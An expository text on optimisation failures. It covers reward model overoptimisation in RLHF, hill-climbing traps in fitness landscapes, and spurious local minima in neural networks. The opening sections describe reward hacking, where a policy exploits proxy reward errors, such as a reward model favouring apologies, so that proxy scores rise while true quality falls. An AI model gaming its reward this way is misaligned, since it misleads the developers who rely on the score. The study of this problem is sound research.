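Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a network called a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the policy to earn a high score from it. The weakness of this procedure is that the policy may learn to give answers unlike any that people compared.

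*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on this problem, which used language models of the GPT-3 generation. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. Its score, the "gold" reward, served as the real target. This model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons.

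They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected, leaving the weights unchanged. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy using the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers.

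If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would reach a maximum of 1.25 at about 1,400 answers, and drawing more would make the chosen answer worse. The proxy's own score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the decline.

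Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure, and it can't hold near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

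### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the proxy would explain why the policy gains less than the proxy predicts, but not why its gold reward falls. If the proxy's score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of an answer's lead in proxy score is real. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would therefore still raise the gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy has some other kind of error.

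A rare error can be enough if it puts bad answers at the top. Suppose 99% of answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy ranks them perfectly. The other 1% are worthless, but the proxy gives them its highest score. It still ranks 98% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, yet best-of-n sampling gives these results:

| Answers drawn | Chance of choosing a worthless one | Average true quality |
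|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

A reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had a flaw of this kind. It had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. When the proxy is inaccurate there, results can look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, then collapse as it moves away. Errors among poor answers do much less damage because optimisation soon makes those answers rare.

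### What later work adds to the curves

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for that exact formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also finds that over-optimisation persists in all the main ways of using preferences, including best-of-n selection.

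Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards. No method can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of the gold rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the ceiling, but slowly. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

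Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but the square-root curve fit better for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

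### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-n sampling needs only the right ranking, because it picks the highest-scoring answer however small the difference. Gradient following also depends on the size of the difference. In the earlier example of a policy choosing between A and B, the slope is proportional to the difference between their rewards. When both actions were equally likely, rewards of 1 and 0 gave a slope of 0.25. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same ranking but a slope of only 0.005.

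Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, generalise this to language models. They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance is the average squared difference between the reward of an answer and the policy's mean reward for that question. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on how far apart they are. Variance also depends on the policy, because only answers the policy is likely to give contribute much to it.

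Let V be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training questions. The theorem gives a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward for any question by a chosen amount:

time ≥ C × V^(−1/3).

The constant C depends on the chosen increase, the length of the answers, the KL penalty and the network. With C fixed, cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues prove that it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

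A developer can multiply all the rewards by ten, which multiplies the variance by a hundred. This works if the rewards are small everywhere, but not if the reward model uses most of its range on answers that the policy hardly ever gives, just as no single step size suited hill E as a whole. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

A second theorem covers a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each answer. For any initial policy of this kind, there are reward models that rank every pair of answers correctly but with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. There are also reward models that rank almost every pair wrongly but raise the true reward quickly, because they give one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. The time needed is then at most proportional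 to 1 divided by that answer's initial probability. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy.

### The experiment with seven rewards

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a reward model as the ground truth. They trained five proxies on pairs of answers labelled by the ground truth. Each proxy had a different share of questions with answers from the initial policy, and the rest came from an existing collection. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between the ground truth's scores while keeping its ranking.

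| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the existing collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

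Training on the compressed ground truth raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. The true reward had a lower variance than any of the five proxies. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

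After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the increase, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on the existing collection. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues say the relationship depends on which reward models one compares.

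Another experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several language models. The best reward model differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score every time, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

*MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update is at least proportional to the reward variance, and uses this result to choose training questions. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to increase their variance, and argues from Razin and colleagues' theorem that the increase speeds up GRPO training.

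### Agreement where the system goes

The internal score must correctly rank both the answers in the original data and those the policy starts giving during training. Errors about answers the policy never gives are harmless. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable answers, even though the reward predicted acceptability well on the training data. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, found that a reward model's errors could stay hidden in the cases that optimisation makes more common.

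The results in Razin and colleagues' table suggest training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's own answers. As the share of these comparisons rose from 0% to 100%, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers rose from 58.7% to 66.0% and the reward variance doubled, but its accuracy on the existing collection fell. Comparisons from the initial policy can become outdated as training changes the policy, so developers may need to collect new ones or let the reward model adapt.

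When outcomes depend on chance, an internal score can rank every outcome correctly and still put the optimum in the wrong place. Suppose one action always leads to an outcome worth 2, while another has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 40% chance of one worth 3, for an average of 1.8. An internal score that assigns 1, 2 and 10 to the three outcomes keeps their order, but the second action now averages 4.6 and scores higher than the first. The internal score has to rank policies correctly by their expected reward. Potential-based shaping preserves this ranking.

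The score must also distinguish between the answers the policy currently gives, so the distinctions it needs to make change as the policy improves. A reward model that only separates nonsense from adequate answers can train a weak policy, but it provides almost no slope once every answer is adequate. A weak policy can't learn from a reward model that only separates good answers from excellent ones, because it produces too few of either.

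## How does a hill climber get stuck?

A hill climber can stop far below the best state even when it has the right score and measures the score's slope exactly. In the two-peak landscape, it stopped on the lower peak because every small move from there led down. Plateaus, ridges and saddle points can also stop or slow it, each for a different reason.

### A plateau, a ridge and a saddle

Suppose a lock has 20 on/off switches and scores 1 if all of them are right and 0 otherwise. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A single flip opens the lock only from the 20 combinations with one switch wrong. From any other wrong combination, every flip leaves the score at 0, so the climber has no slope to follow. It can only try combinations one after another, which takes about 524,000 tries on average. If the score counted the correct switches instead, the climber could test each switch once and finish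 within 20 flips.

Each of these flat combinations is a local optimum under the definition given earlier, because none of its neighbours scores higher. A climber on a plateau, unlike one on a lower peak, can move without lowering its score, but the neighbouring scores give it no basis for choosing a direction.

On a ridge, better states are close by, but the climber's moves don't lead to them. Take the score

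S = x + y − 10|x − y|,

where |x − y| is the size of the difference between x and y. At (0, 0) the score is 0. Raising x alone by 0.1 changes it by 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and so does raising y alone. Lowering either one by 0.1 costs 1.1. Raising both by 0.1 gains 0.2. A climber that adjusts one variable at a time therefore stops at (0, 0), although the ground rises without limit along the line x = y. Smaller steps don't help, because raising one variable by any amount t changes the score by −9t.

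Gradient ascent can change both variables at once, but it also makes poor progress here. The gradient is (−9, 11) on the side where x is larger and (11, −9) on the other side. With a step size of 0.01, a climber at (0.1, 0) moves to (0.01, 0.11), then (0.12, 0.02), then (0.03, 0.13). It crosses the crest at every step and advances along the ridge by only about a tenth of the distance it travels.

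Electrical engineers call a similar difficulty a sliding balance. To measure a component with an alternating-current bridge, an operator turns two knobs until a detector reads as close to zero as possible. If the best setting of each knob depends on the other, the operator has to alternate between them, and each turn improves the reading only slightly.

Gradient ascent also stops at a saddle point, such as (0, 0) on the score S = xy, where the gradient (y, x) is zero. A climber that changes one variable at a time stops there too, because changing only x or only y leaves the score at 0, although raising both by 0.1 would increase it by 0.01.

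With small steps, gradient ascent ends at this saddle only if it starts exactly on the line y = −x. From any other start it eventually moves away, but this can take many steps. With a step size of 0.1, a climber that starts at (1, −0.999) is about 0.04 from the saddle after 38 steps. It then needs about 40 more steps to reach (1, 1).

### Minsky's mesas

Minsky wrote in 1961 that a gradient follower stuck on a false peak must be made to try larger steps or changes. He thought that for really difficult problems, the more fundamental trouble is usually finding any significant peak at all, and he disagreed with the common view that false peaks are the main obstacle to machine learning by hill climbing.

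Minsky had noticed that the scores in such problems often show a "Mesa Phenomenon", in which a small change to a parameter usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. The landscape then consists mostly of flat regions separated by cliffs. A climber that takes small steps wanders and gains little information. It would need steps so large to make progress that the search would hardly count as hill climbing. Minsky offered this as a judgement and gave no figures for how common such landscapes are.

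We can turn the lock into a landscape of mesas by dividing its 20 switches into four blocks of five and awarding one point for each fully correct block. The score now has five levels instead of two. But flipping a switch raises the score only if it completes a block, so a climber that accepts only improvements can reach the top only if every block starts with at most one wrong switch. Of a block's 32 settings, 6 meet this condition. The climber therefore succeeds from (6/32)⁴ of all starting combinations, or about one in 800.

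### What counts as near

Minsky added that hill climbing might still be feasible on a landscape of mesas with a different "heuristic connection", his term for the structure that links related attempts. If one move could change a whole block of the lock to any of its 32 settings, every wrong block would have a move that earns a point, and the climber would have to test at most 4 × 31 = 124 alternatives to open the lock. This changes which combinations are neighbours, but not the combinations themselves or their scores.

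New moves can also remove a local optimum that is a true peak, as a jump of 2 did in the two-peak landscape. Suppose a bag holds up to 10 kg, and the available items are a lamp that weighs 6 kg and is worth 60 and a clock that weighs 8 kg and is worth 90. The score is the total value of the items in the bag, or 0 if the bag is overloaded. If each move adds or removes one item, the bag with only the lamp is a local optimum, because adding the clock overloads the bag and removing the lamp empties it. If a move can also swap one item for another, the climber replaces the lamp with the clock and gains 30. Similarly, the ridge no longer blocks the climber once a single move can raise x and y together.

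Extra moves take time to test. With 100 items, half of them in the bag, there are 100 ways to add or remove an item and 2,500 ways to swap two. If a single move could lead to any combination, every local optimum would be global, but testing all the moves would mean trying every combination. A good set of moves is small and reflects knowledge of the problem, such as where each block of the lock begins and ends.

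Adding moves doesn't prevent very long climbs either. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, point out that a larger neighbourhood can lengthen the longest possible climb but can't shorten it. Every existing uphill path remains available.

### Landscapes made of interacting parts

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape picture in 1932 to describe evolution. Each state is a genotype (an organism's genetic makeup), and its height is the genotype's fitness, or reproductive success. Genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours. In a large population, natural selection removes most harmful mutations, so the population tends to move uphill. Biologists call this a fitness landscape, and computer scientists use the term for any set of states in which each state has a score and neighbours.

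If the effect of each gene doesn't depend on the others, each gene has a best version whatever the rest of the genotype is, so the landscape has only one peak. A second peak requires genes to interact so that a mutation helps in one genotype and harms in another. Biologists call such interaction epistasis, and *Analysis of statistical correlations between properties of adaptive walks in fitness landscapes* describes local maxima as a signature of it.

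Stuart Kauffman's NK model, introduced in 1987, has a setting for the amount of interaction. A state consists of N parts, each 0 or 1. Each part makes a contribution to the score that depends on its own value and on the values of K other parts. As *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* sets out, the score is the average of these contributions:

score = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N.

Each part's contribution depends on K + 1 values and is drawn at random for every combination of them. With N = 20 and K = 2, each part has 2³ = 8 possible contributions, and changing one part affects three of the 20 contributions on average, so neighbouring states have similar scores. With K = 0, the parts don't interact and there is a single peak. With K = 19, changing any part replaces all 20 contributions, so the scores of neighbouring states are unrelated.

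When K = N − 1, we can calculate the expected number of local optima. A state and its N neighbours have N + 1 independent random scores. Each of these is equally likely to be the highest, so the state is a local optimum with probability 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2ᴺ states, the expected number of local optima is

2ᴺ / (N + 1).

For N = 2, the average number of peaks is 4/3, because such a landscape has two peaks a third of the time and one peak otherwise. For N = 20, the average is 1,048,576/21, or about 49,900, and only one of these peaks is the global optimum.

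With so many peaks, a climber soon reaches one. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) studies greedy climbers, which always move to the highest neighbour. When N is large, a greedy climber takes ℓ steps to reach a peak with probability ℓ/(ℓ + 1)!, where (ℓ + 1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to ℓ + 1. Half of greedy climbs therefore end after one step and a third after two. The average is e − 1, or about 1.7 steps.

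A climber that chooses at random among its better neighbours takes longer, on the order of ln N steps (Park, Neidhart and Krug, 2015, *Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape*). For N = 20, ln N is about 3. When K = 0, a random starting state has 10 of its 20 parts wrong on average, so a typical climb takes 10 steps and ends at the global optimum.

The greedy climber stops at a state that is higher than most. On average, only about 0.4/N of all states are higher still. For N = 20 that is 2%, but there are about a million states, so about 20,000 are higher than the one where the climber stops.

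### What measured landscapes look like

Real landscapes are easier to climb than the NK model with K = N − 1. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou and colleagues (2023) used genome editing to measure the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of an *E. coli* enzyme. They grew the bacteria with trimethoprim, an antibiotic that targets this enzyme. The landscape had 514 peaks, but many paths that rose at every step led to the highest ones. According to the Santa Fe Institute's account, most of the peaks were low, and about 75% of simulated populations reached high fitness.

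Some peaks are much easier to reach than others. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* maps 15,673 variants of a stretch of DNA to which the bacterial protein TetR binds, and measures how strongly TetR represses gene activity through each one. One high peak had uphill paths from 8,231 of the variants (52.5%), while another could be reached from only one. A variant with uphill paths to several peaks is counted for each of them, so a population that starts at a variant counted for one peak may climb another.

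*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports a less favourable result for three other proteins that control gene activity, with only a minority of simulated populations reaching high peaks. That share was still almost three times as large as when the researchers shuffled the measured strengths among the genotypes. The shuffled landscapes contained the same heights, so the difference must come from how the heights were arranged. The successful climbs were short and fairly direct. For the regulator CRP, they averaged 3.2 mutations, compared with 2.8 for the shortest possible routes.

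These results come from simulated climbs on measured fitness landscapes, each covering only a small part of a genome. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023) notes that the map of 260,000 variants describes resistance to a single antibiotic. Other proteins may be harder to improve. In a reconstruction of the enzyme β-lactamase, Weinreich found that few of the possible paths to fitter genotypes were accessible.

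### Climbs that take too long

A less well-known way for a climber to fail is to face too long a climb, even if it never meets a false peak. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) describes cases where the climber needs an exponential number of steps to reach any peak, even if there is only one. Exponential growth means that adding a fixed number of parts to the problem multiplies the number of steps, as when each new part doubles it.

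Take the eight combinations of three bits in this order:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

and give them the heights 0 to 7. Each state differs from the next by one bit, and 100 is the only peak. A climber that always takes the smallest available gain visits all eight states. To add a fourth bit, we write the sequence with a 0 in front of each state, then continue with the same sequence in reverse order and a 1 in front. With 20 bits, the climb passes through all 1,048,576 states. In the 1970s Klee and Minty used a doubling construction of this kind against the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programming problems, which ask for the best plan under limits such as a fixed budget.

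This landscape is easy for other climbers. A greedy climber at 000 flips the first bit and reaches 100 in one step, and it would still need only one step with 20 bits.

The Klee–Minty cube also requires many interactions among its parts, so researchers have looked for simpler landscapes with long climbs. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. The table gives the worst-case number of steps for n parts with two values each. The last column is for a climber that always takes the shortest uphill path to a peak.

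| How the parts interact | Longest climb | Greedy climb | Shortest climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | n | n | n |
| One central part with each of the others | Proportional to n² | 2(n − 1) | n |
| In a network without loops | n(n + 1)/2 | Proportional to n² | n |
| Pathwidth up to 2 | Exponential | Exponential | Unknown |
| Pathwidth up to 3 | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |

Pathwidth measures how closely a network of interactions resembles a chain. We arrange the parts in a sequence of overlapping groups, so that any parts that interact directly appear together in at least one group and each part appears only in consecutive groups. We choose the arrangement whose largest group is as small as possible, and the pathwidth is the size of that group minus one.

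For pathwidth 3, Kaznatcheev and Volgering built a chain of small eight-part units in which no interaction involves more than three parts. From a particular starting state, every uphill path is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among uphill moves can make the climb short. Algorithms that don't rely on climbing can still find the global optimum of such landscapes efficiently by working along the chain piece by piece.

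In other landscapes, the length of the climb depends heavily on the climber's rule for choosing steps. Cohen and colleagues describe a landscape with 81 parts that interact only in pairs. The pairs form 40 triangles that share one central part, like the sails of a windmill. The longest climb takes 10,485,751 steps, but from any start there is also a climb of at most 242 steps.

Such long climbs need a huge range of heights. If all heights are whole numbers, each step gains at least 1, so a climb can't take more steps than the difference between the greatest and least heights. In the windmill, the weights grow by a factor of 11 from one group of four parts to the next, and the largest is 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰. If the weights were whole numbers between −10 and 10, a climb with 81 parts that interact only in pairs could take at most 33,210 steps.

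The same problem may affect evolution. Biologists had assumed for over 80 years that a population on an unchanging landscape would typically reach a local peak quickly. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019) reports that Kaznatcheev challenged this assumption with biologically reasonable landscapes where the time to find even a local peak grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) finds that on many landscapes, the time a population takes to find genetic sequences with a new function grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if selection favours the right direction over a broad region.

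### When a stationary point is hard to find

Gradient descent has a similar worst case. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to find a point where the method stops, for a smooth loss on a bounded region such as a square. The method stops where the slope is zero, or at a point on the boundary where every way down leads out of the region. At least one such point always exists, and a computer can easily check whether a given point qualifies.

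"The Complexity of Gradient Descent" proves that finding a point where gradient descent can stop is as hard as any problem that belongs to both of two classes, PLS and PPAD. This is true even for functions of only two variables. PLS covers problems that local search can solve given enough time, and PPAD includes the problem of finding equilibria in games. Computer scientists believe that each class contains problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Given one of the hardest problems from each class, a polynomial-time method for the gradient descent problem would always let us solve at least one of the two in polynomial time.

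The proof depends on extreme precision, for a reason that follows from the bound given earlier on the average squared length of the gradient. With exact gradients and a step size of 1/L, where L is the greatest curvature and the starting loss is F above the minimum, that bound allows at most

2LF / ε²

steps on which the gradient is longer than ε. With L and F both equal to 1, gradient descent finds a gradient no longer than 0.01 within 20,000 steps, however many variables there are. Each further decimal place multiplies this limit by 100, so for a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ the limit is 2 × 10²⁰ steps. Fearnley and colleagues confirm that the problem is hard only at such extreme precision. They also note that it remains easy at any precision if the loss is convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has no false valleys.

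A point with zero gradient may be a saddle point rather than a local minimum. Finding a local minimum is harder than finding a point with zero gradient, and no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every loss of this kind unless P = NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe.

### How far the worst cases reach

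These theorems show that no hill climber can be fast on every landscape, even among those with a simple structure, but not how often the slow cases arise. Researchers constructed the long climbs by choosing the weights, and Kaznatcheev and Volgering also chose the starting state. On a randomly drawn NK landscape with K = N − 1, by contrast, the typical climb ends on a false peak after two or three steps.

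The simplex method is an example of an algorithm that is much slower in the worst case than in typical cases. It takes exponentially many steps on the Klee–Minty cube, but it is usually fast on the large practical problems engineers have used it for over decades. Other linear programming algorithms are guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

The number of peaks is also a poor guide to difficulty. Most simulated populations did well on the *E. coli* landscape, which has 514 peaks. The Klee–Minty cube has only one peak but contains an uphill path through every state. Kaznatcheev and colleagues note that by the late 1990s several studies had found landscapes that weren't rugged but were still hard to optimise. To predict how a climber will do on a particular kind of problem, we need to know how the heights are arranged, where the climber starts and how it chooses among uphill moves.

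## Do bad local optima stop large neural networks?

For decades, many researchers expected gradient descent to leave neural networks stuck at bad local minima of the loss. Engineers now train networks with billions of weights this way, and the fear has faded. But the evidence about spurious local minima, which have a higher loss than the global minimum, is still mixed.

### Why opinion changed

*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) recounts the theoretical reasons for pessimism. Murty and Kabadi showed in 1987 that finding the global minimum of an arbitrary non-convex function is NP-complete, so probably no method can always do it in polynomial time. In 1992 Blum and Rivest showed that training even a very simple network is NP-hard. According to Kawaguchi, such results helped shrink the field, because many researchers moved to methods with convex losses, where every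 local minimum is a global minimum.

Networks later trained well in practice. To explain this, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that almost every high-loss stationary point in a landscape with very many directions is a saddle point.

At a stationary point, the loss of a network with N weights can curve up or down along each of N perpendicular directions. The point can be a local minimum only if the loss doesn't curve down along any of them. If each curvature were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the probability that all of them were positive would be 1/2ᴺ, which is one in four for two weights and about one in a million for 20.

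Real curvatures aren't independent, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on a calculation by Bray and Dean (2007) for random Gaussian landscapes, whose heights vary randomly but smoothly. In these landscapes, the share of directions that curve down rises with the loss. A stationary point far above the global minimum almost certainly has at least one direction that curves down, so nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Many curvatures are also close to zero, which creates plateaus around the saddles. A training run that crosses a plateau slowly can seem to have reached a minimum.

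A network's landscape depends on its structure and its training data, so it isn't random in this sense. Dauphin and colleagues checked the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images of digits and everyday objects. As predicted, the stationary points they found with higher loss had a larger share of downward directions, but the curvatures didn't follow the predicted distribution exactly.

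Even if the same pattern holds in large networks, it only describes how common bad minima are among stationary points, not how often gradient descent reaches them. Gradient descent moves away from most saddles and towards minima, so most runs could still end in a few bad minima with large basins.

Choromanska and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion by comparing networks with a model from the physics of disordered magnets, but they relied on very strong assumptions. Kawaguchi points out that their simplified loss didn't depend on the correct answers, so it was the same whatever the network had to learn. By then opinion had already shifted. The 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reported that poor local minima are rarely a problem in large networks, which nearly always reach solutions of similar quality.

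### Proofs for linear and very wide networks

Kawaguchi replaced the statistical argument with a proof for deep linear networks. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so the whole network computes a linear function of its input. Its loss is still non-convex in the weights, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, u and v. If the input is 1 and the correct output is also 1, the loss is

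½(1 − uv)².

The slopes are −v(1 − uv) and −u(1 − uv). Both are zero only where uv = 1, which gives the lowest possible loss, or at (0, 0). The loss is 0.5 at (0, 0), but it falls to 0.490 at (0.1, 0.1) and rises to 0.510 at (0.1, −0.1), so (0, 0) is a saddle.

Kawaguchi proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network's squared error is global and every other stationary point is a saddle, whatever the network's depth and width. Baldi and Hornik had proved this for networks with one hidden layer in 1989 and conjectured it for deeper ones. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result on local minima to any convex, differentiable loss, if the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output.

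Kawaguchi also covered nonlinear networks, but only by assuming that the input doesn't affect which paths through the network are active. In a real network, different inputs activate different paths, which lets the network compute more than a linear function.

Around 2018, several groups proved that gradient descent reaches the global minimum in networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. The output of such a network is a sum over its units, so it depends linearly on the share of units that have each possible setting of weights. Squared error is convex in the output, so the loss is also convex in these shares. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) notes that these proofs give little guidance on how wide a real network has to be.

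### A student network that gets stuck

A nonlinear network of limited width can have spurious minima that training often reaches. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) examines networks whose output is a sum of ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One network, the teacher, supplies the correct answers, and another, the student, is trained to match them. A student with as many units as the teacher can reach zero loss by copying the teacher's weights, but a computer-assisted proof in the paper shows that spurious minima can still exist for networks of 6 to 20 units. In the paper's experiments, larger networks ended at these minima more often.

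Huang and colleagues explain what these minima look like. Each input is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. The teacher has M units, whose weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, and the student has K units. Huang and colleagues tracked how much each student unit's weight vector overlaps with those of the teacher units and the other student units, rather than simulating every weight. These overlaps are enough to determine the average loss and how it changes during training.

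Student networks trained from 10,000 random starts to match a teacher network with 17 units reached final losses that clustered at a few separate levels. Each level corresponded to a particular number of student units that pointed away from the teacher units they should have matched.

| Units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
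| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The remaining runs ended in other states.

To see how a unit can stay reversed, suppose that a teacher unit outputs ReLU(z) and the student unit that should match it outputs ReLU(−z). For every z,

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

The two outputs are 2 and 0 when z is 2, and 0 and 2 when z is −2. The student's error is therefore exactly proportional to z, and its other units can correct most of it. As a rough example, suppose each of the other 16 units adds an eighth of the missing teacher unit's weight vector to its own. Each is active on half of all inputs, so about eight are active at a time, and together they add roughly z. Some error remains because six or ten are active on some inputs.

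Huang and colleagues find that this compensation cancels the gradient, so the reversed unit doesn't turn back. More reversed units require more compensation, and the arrangement becomes unstable beyond a certain number of them. The traps depend on the type of unit. A version of ReLU that lets through a small negative signal also produced reversed units, but a few runs with smooth, S-shaped units produced none.

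### What extra units change

Giving a student network more units than its teacher is a mild form of overparameterisation, which means having more adjustable parameters than the task needs. Suppose a student is at a local minimum, and we replace one of its units with two copies that each contribute half of the original output. The network still computes the same function, but the copies can now move in opposite directions. If the loss curves down when they do, the old minimum has become a saddle.

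*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two extra units turns several known families of spurious minima into saddle points. Huang and colleagues tested this by making small random changes to the weights at a spurious minimum. The student network moved away if it had an extra unit and otherwise returned to the minimum.

The table shows that one extra unit eliminates the traps with a single reversed unit. Traps with two or more can survive in forms that don't exist in the narrower network. A single extra unit also becomes less effective as the teacher grows:

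| Teacher units | Runs trapped, same width | Runs trapped, one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 54.6% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 78.0% | 18.1% |
| 17 | 86.8% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 92.5% | 51.5% |

In the last column, up to 6.5% of the runs hadn't settled and count as neither trapped nor successful.

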